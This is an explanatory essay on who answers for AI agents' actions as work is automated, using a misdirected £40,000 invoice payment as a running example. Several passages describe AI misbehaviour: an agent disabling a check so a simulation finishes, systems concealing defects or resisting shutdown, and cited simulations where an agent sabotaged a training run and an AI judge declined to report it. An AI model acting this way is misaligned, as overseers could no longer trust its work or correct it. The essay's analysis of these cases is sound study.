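# Human accountability for the actions of AI systems while work is being automated

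## What it means to answer for a machine's actions

Human accountability for AI systems is the principle that a person, or an organisation of people, must answer for what an AI system does. Ordinary office software rarely tested this principle, because a program produced a figure or a draft and an employee decided what to do with it. Companies now give AI systems accounts, passwords and payment rights, and leave them to work for hours at a time. Many lawyers, engineers and officials hold that a human must still answer for the results, at least while machines are taking over work from people. Critics reply that the rule can punish whoever was working most closely with the machine.

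### A payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose a furniture maker hands its incoming invoices to an AI agent. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, looks up the supplier's bank details and tells the bank to pay. Maria, a clerk who used to do all this herself, now approves the agent's payments in one batch at the end of the day. Two of the suppliers have similar names, Harlow Timber and Harlow Trimming. One afternoon the agent matches a £40,000 invoice from Harlow Timber to Harlow Trimming's record. Maria approves 200 payments in 15 minutes, including this one. Harlow Trimming goes bankrupt the following week, and the furniture maker loses the money.

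The loss had many causes, including the agent's bad match, the employee who entered two nearly identical names in the supplier list, the manager who let large payments go out in a batch, and Maria's click. Causation is a matter of fact, and a machine can be a cause just as a burst pipe can.

Moral responsibility is narrower. People usually blame someone only if that person knew, or should have known, what would happen and could have prevented it. Maria had four and a half seconds for each payment, and the manager had never seen the agent confuse two names. There may be nobody who meets these conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

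Liability, the legal form of accountability, means having to pay or be punished for a harm. It can be established without deciding who was morally to blame. The furniture maker still owes Harlow Timber £40,000, because paying the wrong company does not settle a debt. Whether it can get the money back from the software company that sold it the agent depends largely on their contract.

Somebody also has to explain the loss. Harlow Timber's owner calls to ask where the money is, and the auditor calls to ask how the payment got through. The finance director takes both calls. It is her job to have an answer, even though she may have had no part in causing the loss, may deserve no blame and will pay none of it herself.

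In everyday speech, people use the word "responsible" for all of this. If an engineer calls the model responsible for the loss and a lawyer calls the company responsible, both can be right, because the engineer probably means that the model caused the loss and the lawyer means that the company must pay.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Accountability in the strict sense is the duty to explain an action to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if the explanation is inadequate. The most widely used analysis, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

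The relationship fails if any of these parts is missing. A company that publishes a complete log of its agent's payments has been transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless somebody can question the company about the log and act on the answer. The forum can be a court, an auditor, a board, a regulator or a professional body, and a company may have to answer to several of them for the same payment. The actor can be a whole organisation, which helps outsiders who cannot find out which employee did what.

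An AI agent is poorly suited to the role of actor. It can explain what it did, sometimes very well, but it has no salary, licence or savings for a forum to take away. This is one reason people look for a human or a company to hold accountable instead.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Accountability involves a forum judging conduct after the fact, while control means being able to change what happens. A person can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

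### The people around an agent

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as systems that act independently to pursue complex goals over time, using outside tools, with limited or intermittent human oversight. Its opening example is a small vending machine that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude run in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. It found the speciality drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent in the role of "CEO" improved the results considerably in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation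 5 and ordered live fish.

Anthropic had nobody else to hold responsible for the agent in its own office, because it filled three roles at once. It was the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model or system (called the "provider" in European Union law); the deployer, the organisation or person that puts the system to work; and the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. In most cases, different parties fill these roles. The furniture maker is the deployer and the principal of its invoice agent, while the developer is a software company, which may have built the agent on another company's model. If a travel website runs an agent that books flights for a customer, the website is the deployer and the customer is the principal, at least for the booking.

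A delegation chain is the sequence from a human, through one or more agents, to the final action. The finance director's chain is short. She told the invoice agent to pay suppliers, and it paid one. If the invoice agent had passed the search for bank details to a second agent, as the vending system divided its work between a shopkeeper and a "CEO", she would have had one more place to look for the mistake.

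RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary for business leaders, advises companies to decide for every automated task whether a human should be "in the loop", approving decisions, or "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene. It also recommends that each AI system have a documented human owner, one person rather than a committee. Maria is in the loop because no payment goes out until she approves it. If the agent paid suppliers without waiting for her approval, and she could watch the payments and halt them, she would be on the loop and would have to spot a bad payment before the bank sent it. The auditor cannot tell from the arrangement alone whether she could have caught the error.

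Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard having a person approve every action as an extreme form of oversight. They argue that it removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves actions without checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer a mix of audits, monitoring, narrow access rights and automatic cut-offs. A rule that held back every payment above £10,000 until someone had phoned the supplier would probably have saved the furniture maker its money, however tired Maria was. Someone would still have had to write that rule, and could be held accountable for writing it or failing to.

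### From doing the work to signing for it

Maria's change of job illustrates the wider transition. She used to pay invoices herself. Now she specifies how the agent should pay them, supervises it and signs for the result, so her signature vouches for work that she has seen only in summary. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that a growing share of human jobs will consist of this kind of control, along with specifying exactly what one wants, which is surprisingly laborious. The essay cites factories, where people who would once have worked with their hands now monitor assembly lines, program robots and run quality checks.

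METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by their "time horizon", usually quoted as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff estimate how long each task takes an expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025)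 introduced the measure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for the company's Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A client who accepted everything from the best of these agents would still be accepting substandard work more than half the time, so someone has to check each piece. Time horizons measured at 50% success are also a poor guide to accountability, since a payments clerk who got half the invoices wrong would soon be dismissed. The length of task that an agent almost always completes is more relevant. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates the horizon at 80% success from data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. These tasks are messier than METR's,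 and the human times are not directly comparable, because a specialist may finish in a fraction of the time that METR's generally skilled testers need. The rate of improvement on METR's tasks seems more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

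OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August that year, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. At 3.1 to one, a researcher who spent the whole day reviewing would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

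The November instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. That average covers a wide range, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. All these figures are OpenAI's estimates about its own products. The paper also acknowledges that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, a point highlighted in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A person's approval of such work therefore means little unless they have checked it closely.

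How long people will go on working this way is disputed. One forecaster quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) expects runaway AI progress in 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to happen over decades.

### Two questions, and what could settle them

Whether a human should answer for what a machine did is a separate question from whether that human could have done anything about it. The furniture maker can settle who answers in a minute, by writing Maria's name next to the agent in a register. Whether she could have stopped the payment depends on how much time she had, what her screen showed her and whether she had the authority to hold up a batch.

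If the company dismisses Maria, it holds her responsible for an error she had almost no chance of seeing. She becomes what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. People can also escape blame for failures they could have prevented. An engineer at the software company might have been able to add a check for near-identical names in an afternoon, but the furniture maker's auditors will never question her.

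Evidence that someone has a duty to answer for a machine's actions often tells us little about whether that person could have prevented them. Philosophical and policy arguments can establish what accountability is for and whether a given reason for naming a human is sound, but not how many payments a clerk can check in an hour. Statutes and court rulings are the best evidence that a duty exists, though only in one jurisdiction and sometimes only on one set of facts. Even then, a legislature can require effective supervision without anyone knowing how to provide it. Formal models work out consequences from assumptions. For example, a model might show that making deployers pay for errors gives them a reason to buy safer agents if they can tell which agents are safer, but finding out whether they can takes observation.

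Controlled experiments come closest to isolating how accountability affects a person in Maria's position. Researchers tell some participants, chosen at random, that they will have to justify their decisions, and compare how carefully the two groups check a machine's output. The stakes are usually small and the sessions short. Records from deployed systems cover real working days and can show how many actions reviewers approve and how quickly, though a high approval rate could mean inattentive reviewers or a reliable agent. Incident reports show that a particular failure can happen and, if they are candid, who took the blame for it. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, and the organisation that had the accident often writes the report.

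## Arguments for and against keeping a human accountable

The best-known argument for human accountability comes from a page of IBM training material, reportedly from 1979, which says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected the little that is known about the page in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A photograph of it seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by someone who later confirmed that it came from an internal IBM course. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. When Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives about the page, an archivist searched several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that was never archived. The page may well be genuine, but nobody knows who wrote it or whether it ever reflected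 company policy.

The reasoning also assumes that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it, but companies routinely ignore that rule. A finance director, for example, answers for payments that a clerk made. If someone else can answer for a decision, the first sentence supports the milder conclusion that a computer may make the decision as long as a human answers for it. Companies already let agents make decisions, so the milder conclusion is the one worth debating.

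### Why punish anyone?

The obvious reason to look for a human is that a computer has nothing to lose.

Andy Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, calls it silly to say that computers can't be held accountable. He argues that people punish each other because they have few other ways to change behaviour. Engineers can record everything a computer does, rewrite it, or delete it and install a better one, and it would be monstrous to treat an employee like that. His main example is a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers kill or injure 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of them drive off before anyone can read the number plate, whereas a Waymo has the company's name on its side.

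Masley is right that suffering is not the point of accountability. But somebody has to look at the recordings and pay for the repair, and Waymo does so partly because bad publicity costs it money. If a health insurer wants to reject more claims, a doctor might refuse to help because she could lose her licence and the request would leave a paper trail. A model has no licence to lose, and the insurer would not want to correct a model that rejects claims as intended. Patients cannot reprogram the model, so the ease of fixing it helps them only if someone can make the insurer fix it. Masley's argument therefore still depends on the company being accountable.

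### Consequences that come too late

Knowing that they will have to answer for a decision can lead people to decide differently. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that AI agents lack this influence on their decisions. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the run. The failure may mean that the physics is wrong, for instance because a quantity that should stay constant is drifting. The agent could complete its task by loosening the tolerance for numerical error or switching off the check that caught the drift, so that the run finishes. Either change would hide the evidence the scientists most needed.

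A scientist could take the same shortcuts, but she knows beforehand that she may lose her colleagues' trust, or her job, if they find out. The agent has no career to lose. If it takes the shortcut, people investigate, engineers adjust the model and the laboratory tightens permissions, but only afterwards. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry", because the consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system rather than on the component that chose the action. Better foresight does not help much, because an agent may predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and still choose it if its deployment rewards finished runs strongly enough.

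DeBardeleben thinks developers could in principle one day build an AI that fears penalties, but most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. A system that did might conceal defects or resist shutdown to keep its position. Employees also hide mistakes, but few employers would deliberately hire people who do.

Nobody tries to deter an autopilot, so it is harder to explain why deterrence should matter at all for an AI agent. Regulators and courts deal with the companies that build and use the autopilot. DeBardeleben mostly agrees, and does not want to move blame from the deployer to the machine. He argues that the threat of a lawsuit does nothing at the moment when the agent is about to switch off a check, unless the company has already set up a barrier, such as withholding a permission the agent would need or adding a separate reviewer with different information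 from the agent's.

The paper contains no measurements, and DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on human professionals is often weak and sometimes unfair. Fear of the consequences can also help only people who have room to act on it. The manager who let large payments go out in a batch had plenty of room, but Maria had very little because she had four and a half seconds per payment.

### What a review is worth, and to whom

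Companies also respond to consequences, and the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a company much larger than the furniture maker has an agent that makes 10,000 payments a month. One in 1,000 is wrong, and each mistake costs $2,000, for a total loss of $20,000 a month. A thorough human review would cost $6,000 a month, enough to pay someone $36 an hour to spend about a minute on each payment. It would prevent 80% of the losses, or $16,000.

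A deployer that bears the whole loss will pay $6,000 for the review because the review saves it $16,000. If the deployer has shifted 70% of every loss to its suppliers and customers, perhaps through its contracts, the review would prevent just as many mistakes but save the deployer only $4,800. The deployer would then have no financial reason to pay for it.

| Monthly costs | Deployer | Others | Total |
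|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer bears everything, no review | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Deployer bears everything, review | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Deployer has shifted 70%, no review | $6,000 | $14,000 | $20,000 |
| Deployer has shifted 70%, review | $7,200 | $2,800 | $10,000 |

Skipping the review saves the second deployer $1,200 a month and costs everyone else $11,200. The break-even share of the losses is 37.5% ($6,000 divided by $16,000), and a deployer that bears less than that will not review.

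Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, find the same pattern in industrial history. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and garment manufacturers competed at the expense of safety while other people bore the consequences, and they stopped once regulation shifted those consequences onto the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars fit the pattern too. Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They believe safety helped cause commercial success here, though the comparison covers only four companies and there could be many other explanations.

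The calculation assumes that the deployer knows its agent's error rate and will still be solvent when it has to pay for the errors. It doesn't require any individual to be accountable, because a company that pays for its own mistakes has the right incentive whether or not Maria's name is in a register. This is a strong argument for holding deployers accountable, but it supports naming a person only where the company needs one to make sure the checking is done.

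### Someone to pay and someone to explain

The owner of Harlow Timber wants £40,000. The agent has no money, so the owner bears the loss unless the law makes some person or company pay. This argument for compensation is hard to dispute, but it supports charging whoever has assets or insurance, which probably means the furniture maker rather than Maria. Compensation also doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, since an insurer or an industry fund could pay the owner quickly without finding out who caused the mistake.

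Some people would give AI systems legal personhood. Pope Leo XIV opposed this in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He said it would risk leaving victims "to confront a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. The Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports that he also called for institutions that would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

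The premise is that people affected by a decision are owed reasons and need to reach someone who can change it. A supplier who receives only a cheque as compensation still doesn't know whether the same thing will happen next month.

The people responsible for an agent often cannot explain what it did. The finance director knows what she told the agent to do, but not why it confused two names. The agent may offer a fluent explanation, but one reader of Masley's essay commented that an AI's story may have no connection with its computation, whereas a driver's memory of an accident at least comes from thinking that took place. Human bureaucracies sometimes fail to explain their decisions too, such as why an insurer rejected a claim. But the director can explain why the company let the agent send £40,000 without a phone call, and she can get the payment corrected. Similarly, a customer locked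 out of an account by software needs a person who can reopen it more than a perfect description of the error.

Leo's strictest demand was that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force always remain under effective and informed human oversight. This is much narrower than the IBM rule against management decisions by computers. He also argued that machines do not know "from within" what responsibility means. Even people who disagree with that argument could accept that a prisoner should be able to question whoever decided to hold him.

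### Standing behind the product

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made a commercial argument for human accountability in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025). The law assumes that humans own property, have rights and are liable for harm. Nadella said that "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that,'" and argued that nobody can deploy powerful AI until a human promises to cover the losses it causes.

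Patel objected that a society with a more accommodating legal system might go ahead. Nadella answered that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a country with a permissive liability law is hardly a rogue state.

Companies have also given agents accounts and payment rights without waiting for courts to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Nadella could reply that a company takes responsibility for an agent by deploying it, even if the company hasn't thought about it. But then his claim gives no reason to expect any company to hold back. The rule would also suit Microsoft, which can afford to indemnify customers when a start-up cannot.

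In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software engineer Armin Ronacher (2026) thinks that whoever ships a piece of work must take responsibility for it. He believes that machines without feelings can never do so, and that society will insist that someone does. He was writing about open-source software, where AI has made code so easy to write that people cannot keep up with reviewing it. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting when he wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposals from untrusted contributors.

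Ronacher acknowledges a weakness in his own argument. Before the factories, a weaver answered for a bad piece of cloth. Afterwards the factory did, and it simply replaced the cloth. If software becomes that disposable, responsibility may move from the programmer to the company in the same way. He does not know how this would happen, but his premise that somebody must be responsible for the work allows that somebody to be a company.

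### The case against human approval

Ronacher's textile history is also the best introduction to the opposing case. Faster weaving made yarn scarce, faster spinning then created a need for better fibre, and inventors dealt with each bottleneck in turn. Human approval may be another such bottleneck. Ronacher imagines customers' complaints going straight to machines that write the fix, other machines reviewing it, and a human rubber-stamping everything in the morning, which raises the fair question of why anyone would keep the human.

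One answer is that a company can drop the approval and still hold someone accountable. The finance director can answer for 10,000 payments without looking at any of them, just as she answered for Maria's work before the company used the agent. The bottleneck argument is a good one against Maria's new job, but a weak one against keeping the director accountable.

Critics also argue that review will cost more than it saves once machines make fewer mistakes. In the payments example, a review that costs $6,000 a month and prevents 80% of losses saves money only while the losses exceed $7,500 a month, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.0375%, or just under four wrong payments in 10,000. If the agent made one mistake a month, the company would spend $6,000 to save $1,600. Reviewers make mistakes too. If the clerk wrongly changed one correct payment in 2,000, and each such error also cost $2,000,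 the damage would cancel the whole benefit of the review even at the agent's original error rate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human who plays chess alongside a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, though they expect few real jobs to be like chess.

A deployer that bears its own losses should therefore stop reviewing every payment at some point and pay for the occasional mistake. It can still check the payments where mistakes would cost the most. Suppose half the losses come from the largest 5% of payments. Checking those 500 payments would cost $300 and save an average of $800, even with only one mistake a month.

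The company also has to confirm that its agent's error rate is below the break-even point. If a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, they would need to check about 10,000 payments without finding a mistake before the company could be 95% confident of this. That would take a full month of the human review it wants to end, and the company would have to repeat the process whenever the developer replaced the model.

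The objection that human approval gives false comfort is harder to answer. At Maria's speed, one person could approve all 10,000 payments in twelve and a half hours, for $450, but might catch almost no bad ones. The company could easily blame that person for the payments they missed. A manager who trusts the approvals may also decide that nobody needs to phone suppliers about large payments, which would leave the company worse off than if it had no reviewer.

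A second AI is not necessarily a better reviewer. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

Defenders of human accountability can reply that a reviewer needs enough time, the right information and the authority to refuse, and that whoever controls those things should answer for the result. That principle is hard to dispute, but it does not help an auditor tell a real check from a formality. For that, the company needs to record what its reviewers catch and, preferably, plant some errors to test them.

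### How long is the transition?

Forecasts of how long the change in work will last differ enormously.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. They point out that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. AI seemed to be following a similar path in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate most of today's agents. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, supervisory jobs like Maria's could occupy people for most of a career.

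The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. The term refers roughly to AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Until recently, even the group member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

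Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing the evidence is. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

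These forecasts are partly about different events. Lifland and colleagues predict what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict when the economy will have reorganised around AI, which they expect to be slow however fast the technology improves. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. On those odds, if the first kind of AI arrived at the end of 2027, there would be an even chance that people still did most knowledge work at the end of 2037. These are one writer's guesses, but capable AI could arrive early and the transition at work could still be long.

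The compensation argument holds even if the transition is very short, because someone harmed by an agent still needs the money. A simple rule that the deployer pays becomes more important if there is little time to set up insurance schemes or funds. The incentive argument also holds, since the payments calculation works one month at a time, but it becomes less reliable if models change every few months, because the deployer may never learn its agent's error rate. Explanation gets harder as fewer people understand the work. Ronacher already hears from more and more programmers who no longer know what code is in their own projects. Still, a person who can reverse a bad decision remains useful however fast the transition is.

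Deterrence and Ronacher's rule about shipping depend on people making decisions that matter, so both lose force as people make fewer of them. Nadella's argument is the most sensitive to timing, because a very short transition would show that deployment did not have to wait for the law. A short transition also strengthens the case against having people approve every action, since it makes little sense to train thousands of reviewers for a job that will last two years.

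All these arguments assume that courts, auditors and voters can still hold a company accountable. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its own future within 3 to 12 months. If that happened, it would hardly matter whose name was in the register.

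## Whether some harms have no responsible human

A company can always name someone to answer for its AI agent's mistakes, but philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether that person, or anyone else, deserves blame for them. That year, in *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias concluded that machines that learn would cause harms for which it would be unjust to hold any human responsible.

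### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control. For ordinary machines, the instruction manual usually determines who meets these conditions. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no customer would expect that.

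Machines that learn do not fit this division. One of Matthias's examples is an office tower's lift system that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning method but could not have known what the lift would do that day, because the lift had since changed its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Neither the people in the building nor the manufacturer had the foresight or control that responsibility requires, so none of them is responsible. Matthias thinks society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up, so the responsibility gap remains.

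He doesn't think having humans check the machines solves the problem. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He points out that if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machines.

The argument is weakest on foresight. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out errors. But people often answer for risks they know only as a rate. If the furniture maker's agent made 200 payments a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, the company could expect a mistake about once a week. It could foresee that someone would eventually get someone else's money, even though it couldn't foresee that Harlow Trimming would get Harlow Timber's. That is enough to make the company responsible for deciding to use the agent, even if nobody is to blame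 for this particular payment.

The argument also doesn't fully fit today's office agents. Matthias was mainly worried about machines that keep learning while in use, whereas developers usually finish training an agent's model before release and leave it unchanged until the next version. A fixed model can still do something its developer never tested, but the developer can at least test the model before customers use it.

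*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The officer who sent it did not choose this target, and nobody can punish the aircraft. The army could insist on blaming the officer anyway, but then it would sometimes blame him for acts he could not control. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

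That conclusion depends on the special rules of war. Few people think a company may automate its bill payments only if someone is to blame for each mistake. Even if Matthias is right that the responsibility gap exists, anyone who wants to ban a machine because of it still has to explain why that activity requires someone to blame.

### Many hands

Large organisations had this problem before they had learning machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands", because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. Teams build programs from parts written by other teams, and when a program hurts someone, each contributor can blame the others. She also complained that people treat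 bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

Nissenbaum's problem is easier to fix than Matthias's. In a case of many hands, several people may well have been careless, and the difficulty is finding them or deciding what their small faults add up to. Better records could show the furniture maker who entered the two similar names in the supplier list, but they would not have helped the lift manufacturer predict what happened.

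Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that when many people contribute to a harm, there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but he would be callous to shrug and drive on, and he owes the parents an account of what happened.

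Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol's software speeds the car up whenever the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, not half of it, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The testers, regulators and interface designers are responsible too, so there is an abundance of responsibility. Questioning all of them is impractical, and picking out a few is arbitrary.

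One way around this is for somebody to volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a military robot in advance. The furniture maker's register could work the same way if the finance director put her own name in it, but not if she put in Maria's, because Maria did not volunteer and could hardly have refused.

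Kiener makes a good case that there will nearly always be someone who can be asked to answer for a harm. But his kind of responsibility is close to what accountability means in ordinary administration, and someone could accept his whole argument and still think nobody deserves blame. Kiener replies by asking why anyone would need blame once everyone involved has answered properly.

### Wanting someone punished

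One possible reason to seek a responsible human is that people want someone punished. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) cites experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, in which people tended to punish according to what an offender deserved, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence. As robots cause more harm, Danaher expects people to look for a culprit but find no suitable one. The robot lacks the mental states that would make it guilty. Its programmers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk, and any blame they deserve is slight and divided among a large team. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment.

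Danaher thinks missing compensation is much easier to deal with than missing punishment, because compensation does not require anyone to be at fault. Punishing someone who is not at fault defeats the purpose for people who believe punishment must be deserved. Danaher considers treating executives like military commanders, who can be guilty of their troops' crimes, and gives the example of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed him after the Second World War for atrocities his soldiers committed, though his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing.

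Danaher warns that people may find scapegoats or lose respect for the law. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want courts to focus less on retribution and more on reducing harm. The experiments are decent evidence that people want wrongdoers punished, but much weaker evidence of how people will react when a machine hurts someone and investigators find no wrongdoer. Danaher's comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, when the public wanted bankers punished as well as banks, has a similar problem, because many people thought the bankers had done something wrong. Kraaijeveld (2020) goes further in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* and attacks the retributive intuitions themselves.

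A retribution gap would hardly matter in the furniture maker's case, because Harlow Timber's owner wants £40,000 and doesn't particularly want to see anyone in prison. If an AI agent in a hospital had killed his daughter, he might well want someone punished, and the gap would matter a great deal.

### Four gaps in one payment

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing even when the others are present.

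| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody had reason to think the agent confused similar names |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | Maria can't say why the payment looked right, because her screen gave no reason for the match |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | A city council uses the same agent, and its supplier won't disclose how it works |
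| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineer thinks similar names are the customer's problem |

After the wrong payment, the finance director can explain to Harlow Timber's owner how the money left the account and why the company let large sums go out in a batch. That closes much of the gap in moral accountability, but there may still be nobody to blame. If an old email then shows that the manager knew the agent confused similar names and decided to ignore it, the company can blame the manager, but it still can't explain why the agent picked the wrong Harlow that afternoon. In either case, an insurer could pay the £40,000 without closing any of the four gaps.

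The gap in public accountability is the hardest to see from inside a private company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how benefits offices used to rely on case workers, who met citizens and had some freedom to decide. Software moved much of that freedom to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and never meet the citizens. Contractors hired by some American states to automate welfare decisions could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes. Private companies also have to explain themselves to courts and auditors, so the distinction between public and moral accountability is less clear than the table suggests.

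Active responsibility is the only one of the four that concerns the future. If the engineer spends an afternoon adding a check for similar names, the check may prevent a wrong payment and the need for anyone to explain it.

### The case against the gap

Some philosophers deny that Matthias's gap exists, and others think it is nothing to worry about. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. He adds that responsibility takes several forms, so the absence of one does not mean that all are absent. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but sees little reason for concern.

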